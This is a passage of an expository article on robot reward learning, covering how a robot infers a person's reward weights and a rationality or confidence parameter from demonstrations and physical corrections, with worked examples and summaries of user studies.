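# Learning reward functions from human input while modelling confidence in that input

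## How a learner infers a reward from what a person does, and where confidence enters

In reward learning, a field of robotics and machine learning, a machine infers what a person wants from what the person does. The machine looks for a reward function, a rule that scores behaviour by how well it matches the person's wishes, and then plans behaviour that scores well. Its evidence can be a full demonstration of a task, a push on a robot's arm, a choice between two recorded motions, a spoken instruction, or the use of an off switch. This evidence is imperfect because people make mistakes, struggle with the controls, and sometimes care about things that the machine cannot represent. A learner that treats every input as accurate will learn from the mistakes too, so a line of work going back to 2018 has robots estimate both the reward and how much confidence an input deserves.

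A robot arm is carrying a cup to its place on a table, and its planned path runs over a laptop. The person at the table doesn't want coffee spilled on the laptop, so they push the arm aside. Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues gave this task to ten participants in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, a study they presented in 2017. A conventional controller yields to the push but returns to its old path when the person lets go, so the person has to push again. Bajcsy and colleagues argued that the push is evidence that the robot's objective was probably wrong, and that the robot should change the objective as well as its position.

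Inferring the right reward from a correction is hard because one correction can change several things at once. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) points out that dragging a robot arm away from a laptop also changes the arm's position relative to the table edge, lengthens its path and alters its posture. The person could have meant any of these changes.

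### Features, weights and beliefs

To reason about such a push, the robot needs a vocabulary for what people might care about. Most of the work on robot arms uses features, measurable aspects of behaviour such as the distance between the cup and the laptop. For a cup-carrying task of this kind, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, used three:

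- efficiency, the sum of the squared velocities along the motion
- the cup's distance from the table, added up over all time steps
- how far the cup intrudes into an imaginary sphere around the laptop, which is zero as long as the cup stays outside

A trajectory, written ξ, is the sequence of states that the robot passes through during the task. Adding up each feature along the trajectory gives a short list of totals, Φ(ξ). The reward is a weighted sum of them:

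r(ξ) = θ · Φ(ξ) = θ₁Φ₁(ξ) + θ₂Φ₂(ξ) + …

The weights θ determine how much each feature counts and in which direction. For example, the weight on intrusion into the sphere is strongly negative for a person who fears for the laptop and near zero for someone who isn't thinking about it. Bobu and colleagues write a cost to minimise, which is the reward with its sign reversed. In *Physical Interaction as Communication*, Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) scale every feature from 0 to 1 and subtract a penalty for the person's effort, because the robot should do the task well without someone steering it.

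The person knows θ, but the robot does not, so it holds a belief that assigns a probability to each candidate θ. This belief is called the prior before the robot receives the person's input and the posterior afterwards. The set of candidates is the hypothesis space, and the choice of features limits which preferences it can represent. With the three features above, for example, no setting of the weights expresses "keep the cup away from my face".

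### Every input as a choice

The reward function scores only trajectories, but a person's input may take another form, such as the force of a push or the words of an instruction. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, proposed a general way to relate such input to the reward function. They treat anything a person does as a choice from a set of options, called the choice set. A grounding function, ψ, maps each option to robot behaviour, which the reward function can score.

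The off switch is an example. A person can press it or leave it alone, so the choice set has two members. Leaving it alone stands for the trajectory the robot was about to complete, and pressing it stands for the trajectory up to that moment, followed by standing still. If the person presses it, the robot learns that standing still is probably better than the rest of its plan, which is a comparison between two trajectories. Jeon and colleagues analyze many inputs this way, and the table lists the main ones.

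| Input | Choice set | What the choice stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on offer | The trajectory the person picks |
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory the person shows |
| Physical correction | Every displacement of the arm that the person could have caused | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the new position |
| Off switch | Press, or do nothing | Standing still from that moment on, or the rest of the plan |
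| Instruction | Every instruction the robot could expect | All trajectories that fit the words, each equally likely |
| Praise or punishment | +1 or −1 | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |
| State of the room | Every state the room could have been in | The past human behaviour that would have led to that state |

Much of what a person's choice means depends on the options they passed over. For example, a robot that never moved would obey the instruction "Do not go into the water." But a person who wanted the robot to stay put would have said so. A learner that models the instruction as a choice among many possible instructions can therefore infer that the person doesn't want the robot to stay put.

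The choice set is known in a comparison, but in most other cases the designer has to guess it, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) gives an example in which someone with limited control of a joystick tries to show an assistive arm how to carry coffee upright, and their best attempt still spills three quarters of it. The robot assumes that they could have shown any trajectory, including a perfect one, so it chooses the hypothesis "spill it" over "keep it upright".

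A demonstration can also be modelled in different ways. Jeon and colleagues treat it as one choice among whole trajectories. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) treat it as a series of choices, one action at a time, because nobody can choose a complete trajectory in advance when chance affects what happens.

### The noisy-rational model and the update

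If people always picked the best option, every input would be a hard constraint: the true reward must rank the chosen option at least as high as all the others. A single slip would then rule out the truth. The standard remedy is the noisy-rational or Boltzmann model, in which better options are more probable but none is impossible:

P(c | θ, β) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over all options c′ in the choice set. The rationality coefficient β sets how closely choices follow the reward. At β = 0 the person picks at random. As β grows, the probability concentrates on the best option, and in the limit the hard constraint returns. The notation is not quite standard. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) also uses β to scale the noise added to simulated feedback, and there a larger value means less reliable input.

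Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form of the Boltzmann formula by assuming that a person satisfices, meaning that their choices fall short of the best reward by some amount ε on average. The formula is the distribution that meets this condition while assuming as little else as possible, and a larger shortfall gives a lower β. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) derives the same formula from axioms about consistent choice. One of these axioms, that the relative odds of two options do not depend on what else is available, is questionable for robot motion. If the choice set contains one straight route and nine nearly identical detours, all with equal reward, the formula predicts a detour nine times in ten, though the person would see only two ways to go. Economists address this problem with the nested logit model, which groups similar options so that they compete mainly with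 each other.

With the choice model in place, learning is an application of Bayes' rule:

P(θ | c) ∝ P(c | θ, β) · P(θ)

The learner raises or lowers the probability of each candidate θ according to how likely the person's choice would be under that θ. For several inputs, it multiplies the likelihoods together, assuming the inputs are independent given the reward. Jeon and colleagues give every input its own choice set, grounding and β, so a learner can combine a demonstration, two corrections and a press of the off switch in a single update. The robot can also use this formalism to choose which type of input to ask for, by picking the one with the largest expected information gain. In the environments they tested, demonstrations were the best choice at the start and comparisons were better later. They suggest that a person's decision to use one type of input when others were available is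 also evidence.

This framework describes how to build models of human input. Whether people's pushes and sentences actually follow the Boltzmann formula is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between types of input.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot can carry the cup straight over the laptop or around it. The only feature, passing over the laptop, totals 1 for the straight route and 0 for the detour. The robot initially assigns a probability of one half to each of two hypotheses, θ = −1 and θ = +1. If θ = −1, the person wants the cup kept away from the laptop, and the detour's reward is higher by 1. If θ = +1, the straight route's reward is higher by 1.

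The person picks the detour. The probability of that choice is e^β / (e^β + 1) if θ = −1 and 1 / (e^β + 1) if θ = +1. The priors are equal, so the posterior probability that θ = −1, "leave the laptop alone", is also e^β / (e^β + 1).

| Assumed β | Probability of "leave the laptop alone" after one choice |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.95 |

The person did the same thing in every row, but the robot learns nothing at β = 0 and is nearly convinced at β = 3. In this example, each detour adds β to the logarithm of the odds, so three detours at β = 1 shift the robot's belief as much as one detour at β = 3. Confidence therefore enters through β, which sets how much a single input counts as evidence. A higher β also makes a mistaken input more misleading. If the detour had been a slip by somebody who did not mind the laptop and preferred the short way, the robot at β = 3 would assign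 95 percent probability to the wrong hypothesis.

A value of β can be interpreted only once the scale of the rewards is fixed. A reward gap of 3 at β = 1 gives the same probability, 0.95, as a gap of 1 at β = 3, because the formula contains only the product of the gap and β. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* concludes that any claim about the right value of β is meaningless without a fixed reward scale. Bobu and colleagues fix the scale by allowing only weight vectors of length one, which makes the β values for different hypotheses comparable.

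Designers usually set β by hand. Ghosal and colleagues observe that earlier work often left it out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one rule-of-thumb value for every type of feedback. According to *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most current Bayesian methods for learning rewards from demonstrations still need the designer to supply β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the same practice in training language models on human comparisons, and proposes varying β so that some comparisons count more than others.

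### Four things called confidence

Anyone who wants to estimate this number has to know what it measures, and the literature uses "confidence" for at least four different things.

One kind of confidence is the learner's certainty about the weights, which is a property of the posterior. Jonnavittula and Losey measure it by Shannon entropy, which is high when the belief is spread out and low when it is concentrated. In the laptop example, the entropy is 1 bit at β = 0, 0.84 bits at β = 1 and 0.28 bits at β = 3. *RewardUQ* (2026) addresses this kind of certainty for language models, where a reward model trained on a finite set of comparisons should report upper and lower bounds along with its score. Certainty about the weights depends on β but is different from it. Ghosal and colleagues prove that a learner grows more certain as its assumed β rises, whether or not the person's input is reliable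 enough to justify that β.

β is traditionally read as the person's reliability, meaning how often they pick what is best by their own standards when using a given interface. Reliability can vary between people and with the task, since answering a comparison may be much easier than steering a robot arm with seven joints. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) describes a model in which annotators' rationality depends on context and is learned together with the reward.

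A person can also be perfectly reliable and still give input that the robot cannot explain. In the example that opens *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), somebody pushes the arm because they want it farther from their body, but the robot has no feature for that distance. A learner with a fixed, high β must still choose from its hypothesis space, and may conclude that the person wants the cup closer to the table. Keeping a full probability distribution over the hypotheses does not help because, as Bobu and colleagues point out, such methods compare the hypotheses without checking whether any of them is correct. Bobu and colleagues therefore measure how well the learner can explain the input at all, and call this measure situational confidence.

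Finally, a learner can ask the person how sure they feel. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), 480 annotators judged images of digits and could answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each digit. The closest equivalent in robotics is probably the slider in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), which people used to compare two trajectories. But the slider records how much better one trajectory is, which differs from confidence because a person can be quite certain of a slight preference.

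Methods that infer a reward from pushes, demonstrations or drawings mostly model how certain the learner is about the reward weights, how reliable the person is, and how well the learner can explain the input. They tend to combine the last two into a single number. Researchers seldom ask people how sure they feel.

### Where estimating β came from

That double use of β comes from work on robots that had to stay out of people's way. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) wanted a small quadcopter to cross a room where someone was walking. The quadcopter predicted the walker's path with a Boltzmann model of a person heading for a known goal by the most direct route. Such a model fails when the person steps around a coffee spill that the robot cannot see. Fisac and colleagues noticed that this failure could be detected,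 because the walker suddenly looks irrational under the robot's model. So they stopped treating β as a fact about the human, renamed it "model confidence", and had the robot estimate it while flying.

The robot estimates β with another Bayesian update. After each observed step, it multiplies its belief in every candidate β by the probability that this β gave to the step. Steps straight towards the goal favour high values, and sideways steps favour low ones. About ten candidates, spaced logarithmically, were enough, which keeps the update fast. Between steps, the belief moves back towards uniform, so older observations count for less. When β is low, the person's predicted positions spread out. The planner rejects any path with more than a 1 percent estimated chance of collision, so it then keeps the robot farther from the person.

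To test the method, Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared the adaptive estimate with two fixed values, β = 0.05 and β = 10. When the robot's model was complete, all three did about equally well. With the unseen spill, the adaptive robot almost always kept a safe distance, while both fixed versions came closer, and it reached its goal sooner. When people walked to a goal missing from the model, all three versions kept similar distances, but the adaptive robot was several seconds faster. The walkers could not react to the simulated drone. The group also flew a real quadcopter around a person as a demonstration.

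A wrong model led to a bad forecast in that experiment, but in reward learning it leads the robot to adopt a wrong objective and keep pursuing it after the person has let go. Bobu and colleagues applied the idea to reward learning by inferring θ and β jointly from the same input.

Under the new reading, a low β means that the input fits poorly with everything in the robot's hypothesis space, but the cause is ambiguous. The person may have been clumsy, they may have wanted something for which the robot has no feature, or the designer may have guessed the choice set wrongly. These causes call for different responses, such as asking for another try after a clumsy one or adding a missing feature, and there are proofs that behaviour alone cannot fully separate what a person wants from the errors they make. A high β is also possible when the person wants something outside the hypothesis space.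 Bobu and colleagues concede that the robot may still be able to explain such a person's input rather well, in which case it mistakes a missing feature for a little noise. They expect this to happen more often as hypothesis spaces grow richer, and the only remedy they offer is much more input, until no single hypothesis can explain all of it.

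## Inferring reward and confidence from whole demonstrations

In a whole demonstration, the person controls the entire motion, usually by guiding the robot arm by hand in gravity compensation mode, in which the motors carry only the arm's own weight. The learner then has one complete trajectory and as much computing time as it needs. Bobu and colleagues used this setting to infer θ and β together in the most direct way.

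Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011) had already estimated β along with the reward in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, with a prior on both. Their algorithm draws a candidate reward function and a candidate β, computes how someone with that pair would act, and accepts or rejects the pair according to how well it predicts the observed actions. They treated β as a property of the demonstrator, and they wanted to find behaviour that scores higher than the demonstrator's on the demonstrator's own reward function. Bobu and colleagues use much the same mathematics to judge whether the robot's hypotheses can explain the demonstration at all.

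### The algorithm

The learner holds a joint belief b(θ, β), which assigns a probability to every pair of weights and confidence. A demonstration ξ changes it by Bayes' rule:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(ξ | θ, β) · b(θ, β)

Here P(ξ | θ, β) is the noisy-rational formula with whole trajectories as the options. Ideally its sum would run over every trajectory that the arm could follow, and the belief would cover every possible θ and β. Both are continuous spaces, so no computer can do this exactly. Bobu and colleagues replace them with finite sets:

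1. They draw weight vectors at random and have TrajOpt, an off-the-shelf trajectory optimiser, find the best trajectory for each. The resulting 1,500 trajectories stand in for the whole choice set.
2. They let each of the three features (efficiency, distance from the table, intrusion near the laptop) carry a penalty of 0, 0.5 or 1, and rescale every combination to length one. This leaves 19 distinct weight vectors.
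3. They allow nine values of β, spaced roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale: 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100.
4. They start with equal probability on all 171 pairs.
5. For each demonstration, they compute how probable it is under every pair, multiply that into the belief, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Summing the final table over β gives the belief about the weights. For a fixed θ, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to β is the demonstration's reward minus the model's average reward at that β, so the best-fitting β is the one at which the two are equal. The estimate of β is the highest value on the grid if the demonstration scores better than everything in the sample, and the lowest if it scores worse than the sample's unweighted average.

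When the demonstration scores badly under every θ, all the probability moves to the lowest values of β. At those values the hypotheses make almost the same predictions, so the demonstration provides almost no evidence for one over another, and the belief about the weights stays close to the prior. The learner therefore ignores the input without needing a separate rule for doing so.

Bobu and colleagues illustrate this with three demonstrations. After a simulated, perfect demonstration of keeping the cup near the table, the robot placed most of the probability on the right weights at the highest β. A real person's attempt at the same task also led it to the right weights, but with a moderately high β and a lower peak. The third demonstration, also simulated and perfect, kept the cup away from the person's body, a feature the robot lacked. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over all 19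 weight vectors at the lowest values of β. It had less confidence in this demonstration than in the real person's imperfect one because it could not represent the missing feature.

### Why the weights need a fixed length

Step 2 rescales every weight vector to length one to fix the scale of β. Otherwise, doubling every weight and halving β would leave every trajectory's probability unchanged, so the two descriptions would fit any data equally well.

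Economists face the same ambiguity in the logit model, their name for the Boltzmann formula. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, notes that the data identify only the products of the scale parameter and the coefficients, and that it is common to set the scale to 1 and estimate the coefficients freely. Bobu and colleagues instead fix the length of θ and leave β free. The two conventions hold the same information, because if β is 1 and the weights can take any size, the length of the weight vector takes the place of β. A learner with unrestricted weights therefore already estimates confidence implicitly.

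Even with the length fixed, β depends on the units of the features. Measuring the distance to the table in centimetres instead of metres reduces the β that suits the hypothesis "stay near the table" a hundredfold. For this reason, Bobu and colleagues rely on relative values of β and suggest using a few simulated demonstrations to decide which values count as low for a given task.

### Three routes

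A small example shows how the extra unknown affects learning. Suppose the robot can take one of three routes. Route L avoids the laptop, S is the shortest, and H keeps a distance from the person's body that the robot has no feature for. The robot considers two hypotheses. Under hypothesis 1, the laptop matters, and the rewards of L, S and H are 1, 0 and 0.3, since H passes a little farther from the laptop than S. Under hypothesis 2, only the length matters, and the rewards are 0, 1 and 0.

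For hypothesis 1 at β = 3, the exponentials of β times the reward are 20.09, 1 and 2.46, which add to 23.55. Dividing each by this sum gives the choice probabilities. The same calculation gives the other entries in the table.

| Route | Hypothesis 1, β = 3 | Hypothesis 2, β = 3 | Either hypothesis, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | 0.853 | 0.045 | 0.333 |
| S | 0.042 | 0.909 | 0.333 |
| H | 0.104 | 0.045 | 0.333 |

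The person shows H. With β fixed at 3, H has a probability of 0.104 under hypothesis 1 and 0.045 under the other, so a learner that starts with even odds gives hypothesis 1 a probability of 0.70. H is unlikely under both hypotheses, but this doesn't affect the learner's result, because updating on θ alone uses only the ratio of the two probabilities.

Now suppose the learner also considers β = 0, with equal prior probability on all four pairs. The likelihoods of H are 0.104, 0.045, 0.333 and 0.333, which add up to 0.816. The posterior probability of hypothesis 1 is (0.104 + 0.333) / 0.816, or 0.54, which is close to its prior of 0.5. The two pairs with β = 0 together have probability 0.82, a clear sign that H doesn't fit either hypothesis well.

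| Routes shown | Hypothesis 1, β fixed at 3 | Hypothesis 1, β either 0 or 3 | Probability that β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| H, H | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.94 |
| L | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.43 |
| L, L | above 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| L, L, L | above 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.11 |

The difference grows if the person shows H a second time, perhaps because the robot misunderstood the first demonstration. The learner with a fixed β becomes more confident in its mistaken conclusion, reaching 0.84, while the learner that estimates β moves back towards even odds and becomes more certain that it doesn't understand the demonstrations.

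This protection makes the cautious learner slower to learn when the person demonstrates L, the choice hypothesis 1 predicts. After one demonstration, the fixed learner assigns hypothesis 1 a probability of 95 percent. The cautious learner assigns it only 76 percent, because it still allows for the possibility that the person picked L at random, and it needs three demonstrations to reach 95 percent.

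How much the learner gives up depends on the prior over β. Suppose the designer gives β = 0 a prior probability of one in ten instead of one half. A single L then takes the probability of hypothesis 1 to 0.92, almost as high as it gets with the fixed learner, but a single H takes it to 0.63, so much of the protection is lost. A designer who starts from a uniform prior over a grid, as Bobu and colleagues did for lack of prior information, also makes this trade by choosing which values go on the grid.

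Whether the protection changes the robot's choice depends on its prior. With even prior odds, both learners would choose route L after seeing H, because L has the higher expected reward whether the probability of hypothesis 1 is 0.54 or 0.70. If the prior probability of hypothesis 1 were 0.4, the robot would initially plan to take the short route. After one H, the fixed learner would raise that probability to 0.61 and switch to L, while the cautious learner would raise it to only 0.44 and keep to the short route. Neither would take route H, which the person wanted, because neither has a hypothesis that ranks H first.

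Some caution about the demonstrator's rationality may improve learning when demonstrations are few. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* includes a test in simulated grid worlds, with demonstrators ranging from random to optimal and a learner that assumed various values of β. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed a less rational demonstrator than the true one. Underestimating β slightly also seemed safer than overestimating it. The simulated demonstrators did follow the Boltzmann formula, so the test doesn't show the effect of missing features.

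### Twelve people and a seven-joint arm

Bobu and colleagues tried the method on demonstrations from 12 people. After some practice, each person guided a seven-jointed JACO arm as it carried a cup of coffee from the upper shelf of a cupboard, across a laptop, to just above a table. The experimenters told participants what to care about. Because the robot's hypothesis space always held the same three features, these instructions determined whether it contained what the person was trying to show. The experimenters computed the robot's belief from single demonstrations and from all 12 together, in four situations.

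Participants had to keep the cup away from the laptop, and distance from the laptop was a feature the robot knew. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the right weights, while the other two came too close to the laptop. With all 12 together, the learner still picked the right weights, and its belief became more concentrated on them. But β, which measures how precisely people demonstrated what they wanted, peaked at around 1, compared with 100 for one of the good demonstrations alone. Both results make sense given ten good demonstrations and two poor ones.

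In this case, participants kept the cup away from their own body, and the robot had no feature for that distance. None of the 19 weight vectors explained the demonstrations well, so the belief stayed nearly flat over the weights and concentrated at low values of β. Pooling the 12 demonstrations moved even more probability to the lowest β values on the grid. The three-route example gives the same pattern for H.

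**A missing feature correlated with a known one.** Participants received the same instruction but started from a different position. Some took a route that kept the cup away from their body and, by coincidence, from the laptop. The learner inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Others took the shortest path that avoided their body, which passed near the laptop, and β stayed low for them. When both groups were pooled, the learner slightly favored the laptop hypothesis, but with less confidence than when people really were avoiding the laptop.

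Bobu and colleagues find this result somewhat reassuring, because a robot that avoids the laptop also does what the person wanted. This holds only while the laptop and the person stay where they are. If somebody moves the laptop to the other side of the table, the robot will adjust its path to avoid the laptop and may carry hot coffee past the person, and its high β will not have indicated the problem. In a short summary of the work, *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, Bobu (2020) writes that poorly explained input always led to low confidence, however many inputs there were, but the demonstrations that happened to avoid the laptop are an exception.

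**A known feature that is hard to demonstrate.** The last task was to keep the cup close to the table. The robot already had this feature, defined as the distance from the table summed over all time steps. By that definition, the ideal motion drops straight to the table and slides along it. Most people instead lowered the cup gradually, which looks smoother and more natural, and the learner treated the difference as noise. From the one demonstration that Bobu and colleagues highlight, it favoured several weight vectors that emphasise the table, with none clearly the best. From all 12 demonstrations together, it identified the right weights, with a fairly high β.

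The participants did what they were told, but the formula for the feature didn't match what people mean by "close to the table", so it would be odd to call them irrational. The estimate of β can't show whether the fault lies with the person or the formula. The recovery is also less general than it looks, because the 12 demonstrations came from 12 different people who had all received the same instruction. A robot in a home would more likely see one person repeat one habit. The update would treat each repetition as independent evidence, and nobody tested whether it would still settle on the right weights.

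The four cases are a plausible but limited first test with real people. In this part of their work, Bobu and colleagues judged success by inspecting the resulting beliefs. They did not have the arm carry out what it had learned or compare the result with a learner whose β was fixed. The evidence that estimating β improves a robot's behaviour comes from their separate experiment with physical corrections.

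### What limits the method

The most obvious limit is that the grid grows quickly with the number of features. With three penalty levels per feature, k features give 3ᵏ − 2ᵏ distinct weight vectors, which is 19 for three features and 58,025 for ten. With nine values of β, the table for ten features would have more than half a million entries, each with its own sum over the sampled trajectories. The grid is also coarse, so a person whose true weights lie between its points will look slightly noisy even if they make no mistakes.

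Bobu and colleagues say a larger problem would need sampling methods like the one Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis used, or a search for the single most likely answer. Methods for inferring rewards have scaled up since then, mostly without estimating β. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* learns a distribution over reward functions for two Atari games from raw pixels. In its experiments, however, the learner received the same β that generated the demonstrations, and the paper leaves inferring β to future work.

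*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) estimates each demonstrator's expertise and a score for every action, and tests this on simulated continuous-control tasks. It assumes that all demonstrators mix the same good behaviour and the same bad behaviour in different proportions. The model therefore always attributes a low expertise estimate to the demonstrator's behaviour and does not account for the possibility of a missing feature.

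The sample of 1,500 trajectories is a weaker point than the grid. Every trajectory in it is optimal for some mix of the three features, so the learner compares a person's motion only with machine-generated optimal ones. Bobu and colleagues concede that they can't justify this choice in theory but say it works well in practice. The choice matters because the best-fitting β depends on the average reward in the sample. If the sample were full of trajectories that steer clear of the laptop, a person who did the same would no longer stand out.

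In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) studied how much the sample of trajectories affects what a robot learns. The Boltzmann model learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many of the sampled trajectories and too much from one that resembles few. They proposed a variant that gives a trajectory less weight the more sampled trajectories have similar features. To compare the two models, they took demonstrations from 12 people on a seven-joint arm and repeated the inference with ten different samples of each size, from 10 trajectories up to 1,000.

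For a single demonstration of avoiding the laptop, the Boltzmann model's inferences varied significantly more from sample to sample than the variant's when the samples held 100 trajectories or fewer. The difference disappeared at 300 and 1,000 trajectories, which is mildly reassuring about a sample of 1,500. But when people kept the cup away from their body, the two models differed only at 1,000 trajectories, and when the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. The researchers could not measure accuracy, a stronger standard than consistency, because nobody knew the participants' true weights.

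The same researchers ran an online experiment on the choice formula itself. People chose a route around an obstacle in a simple grid. With one good route on each side, 47.5 percent went left. Another group saw two more routes on the right, very similar to the one already there. The Boltzmann model predicted that the share going left would fall to 23 percent, but it was 41 percent. This group had only 37 people, and the task was far simpler than steering an arm. The error is still large, and the Boltzmann model's critics would expect it when some options are near-duplicates.

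A learner that uses the wrong formula for how people choose will assign low probability to their behaviour, even if it has every feature they care about. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish this from a missing feature, since both lower β. Their method also uses a single β for all the features, whereas *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives each feature its own.

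The whole calculation also runs offline. This matters little for demonstrations, because the person has finished before the computation starts. But Bobu and colleagues judged a grid over the weights too slow for someone who is pushing on a moving robot arm and expects it to respond.

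## Inferring reward and confidence from physical corrections in real time

Methods for physical corrections keep a single best estimate of the weights, θ̂, and shift it after each push, rather than keeping a belief over a whole grid of weights. Bajcsy and colleagues developed the basic version in 2017. Their robot learns from every push as though the person meant all of it, and most later work has looked for ways to learn less from unreliable pushes.

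### From a push to new weights

The robot plans the best trajectory for its current weights, ξ_R, and follows it with an impedance controller, which acts like a spring between the arm and the plan. When somebody pushes, the arm gives way and the robot measures the push as a set of joint torques, u. It then does three things:

1. It bends its plan in the direction of the push: ξ_H = ξ_R + μA⁻¹U. Here U holds the push at the current time step and zeros at all others, and μ sets how far the plan bends. The matrix A ties each point on the trajectory to its neighbours, which keeps the bend smooth and the two ends in place.
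2. It compares the feature totals of the bent trajectory with those of the plan: ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R).
3. It shifts the weights by θ̂′ = θ̂ + αΔΦ, where α is a learning rate, and plans again.

Suppose the plan has five points, each 30 cm above the table, and the person presses down at the third. With a simple choice of A, a push that lowers this point by 10 cm lowers its neighbours by 5 cm, so the heights become 30, 25, 20, 25 and 30 cm. The total distance from the table falls from 150 to 130 cm. With α = 0.01, the weight on that distance falls by 0.20, and the robot will favour lower paths for the rest of the task, including in parts of the path that the person did not correct.

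The third step follows from the noisy-rational model. Bajcsy and colleagues assume that the bent trajectory is roughly what the person wants and that people prefer small pushes to large ones. Summing over every alternative trajectory would take too long, so they approximate the sum using only the robot's own plan. The log-likelihood of the push is then θ · ΔΦ plus terms that don't involve θ. A Gaussian prior adds a penalty for moving the new weights away from the old ones, and maximising θ · ΔΦ − ‖θ − θ̂‖²/(2α) gives a step of αΔΦ.

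This formula has no β. Including it would make the step αβΔΦ, so a fixed learning rate amounts to a fixed confidence, the same for a careful correction as for an accidental bump.

The approximations seem to worsen performance only slightly, at least in simple cases. Losey and colleagues compared the fast rule with a full Bayesian update in a flat simulated world where the weight could take only two values. When the simulated person followed the assumed model, normalised regret was 0.62 for the fast rule and 0.55 for the full update.

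The ten people in the 2017 study corrected a robot that carried a cup at a bad angle, too high above the table, or over a laptop. They used less force and spent less time correcting the robot that learned than one that only gave way when pushed, and the learning robot did the tasks better (p < 0.0001 for each). They also rated it as more understanding, less effort to work with and more collaborative, though no easier to predict. But each task had only one unknown weight, so a push could teach the robot too much or too little about that feature but couldn't teach it about the wrong one.

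### One push, several features

With more features, it can. Suppose the downward push in the example also moves the cup nearer the laptop, raising the total for intrusion into the laptop's space by 10. The same update then raises the weight on intrusion by 0.10, and the robot starts to treat closeness to the laptop as something the person likes.

Bajcsy, Losey and two colleagues proposed a remedy in 2018. They started from the premise that real users don't give optimal corrections that isolate what they want to change, according to the abstract in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018). The robot instead assumes that a person means to change only one feature at any given moment. It finds the feature whose total changed most, updates that feature's weight and leaves the others unchanged. In the example, the weight on distance from the table still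 falls by 0.20, but the weight on intrusion doesn't change. The features have to share a common scale, or the robot would nearly always pick the one with the largest units.

Losey and colleagues tested this with a simulated person who wants the cup lower but tends to pull it towards their own body by accident. A robot that updated all its weights at once first learned that closeness to the person mattered, and the person then had to undo the mistake. The person corrected that robot for 5.24 time steps on average, compared with 3.56 for a robot that updated one feature at a time. When the person made perfect corrections, the two robots behaved identically.

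Under the one-feature rule, the robot still attributes every push to some feature it knows, even when the person cares about something it can't represent. The rule limits how many wrong inferences the robot can make from a push, but the robot has no way to conclude that a push is unrelated to all the features it knows.

### Tracking uncertainty about the weights

To represent uncertainty about the weights, Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, replaced the single estimate with a mean θ̂ and a covariance matrix P, whose diagonal holds each weight's variance. Their robot shows a trajectory, receives a correction and updates its estimate before the next attempt, so it does not learn during a motion.

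They update both quantities with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking something hidden through noisy measurements. The hidden quantity is the person's weights, which may drift a little because people don't always know exactly what they want. The measurement is the feature totals of the corrected trajectory. Leaving out the drift, the update is:

θ̂′ = θ̂ + KΔΦ, with K = PHᵀ(HPHᵀ + N)⁻¹

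P′ = (I − KH)P

The matrix H describes how strongly each weight affects the feature totals of the best trajectory, and N is the assumed noise in the person's corrections. The first line is the earlier rule with the matrix K in place of the learning rate α.

For example, suppose both weights start with a variance of 1 and the noise is also 1. The laptop is close to the robot's path, so its entry in H is 1, while the table is farther away and has an entry of 0.2. After one correction, the variance of the laptop weight falls to 0.50 but that of the table weight falls only to 0.96, so the robot has learned much more about the laptop than about the table.

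When the robot is uncertain about a feature's weight and the person is still willing to help, it can choose starting positions or layouts in which that feature matters. Once the person has stopped helping, it can plan cautiously by considering weights one standard deviation either side of the mean and preparing for the worst of them. For example, if it isn't sure whether the person minds coffee being carried over the table, it will go around the table.

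Losey and O'Malley tested the filter only in simulation, across 48 layouts. Their simulated person corrected only the worst point of each trajectory, which violates the filter's assumption of unbiased Gaussian noise. The filter still had lower error and regret than a fixed learning rate.

This kind of uncertainty doesn't help the robot deal with a push that makes no sense to it. ΔΦ, the only term that depends on what the person did, doesn't appear in the formula for P′, so the variance shrinks by the same amount whether or not the push makes sense. For the same reason, the robot can compute its next covariance before the person touches it, and Losey and O'Malley rely on this when they choose layouts.

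### Comparing a push with the easiest alternative

Bobu and colleagues look for the missing information in the push. Someone who wants the cup closer to the table should push it straight down. If they push mostly sideways and the cup sinks a little, a much gentler downward push would have lowered it just as far, so the extra effort suggests they wanted something else.

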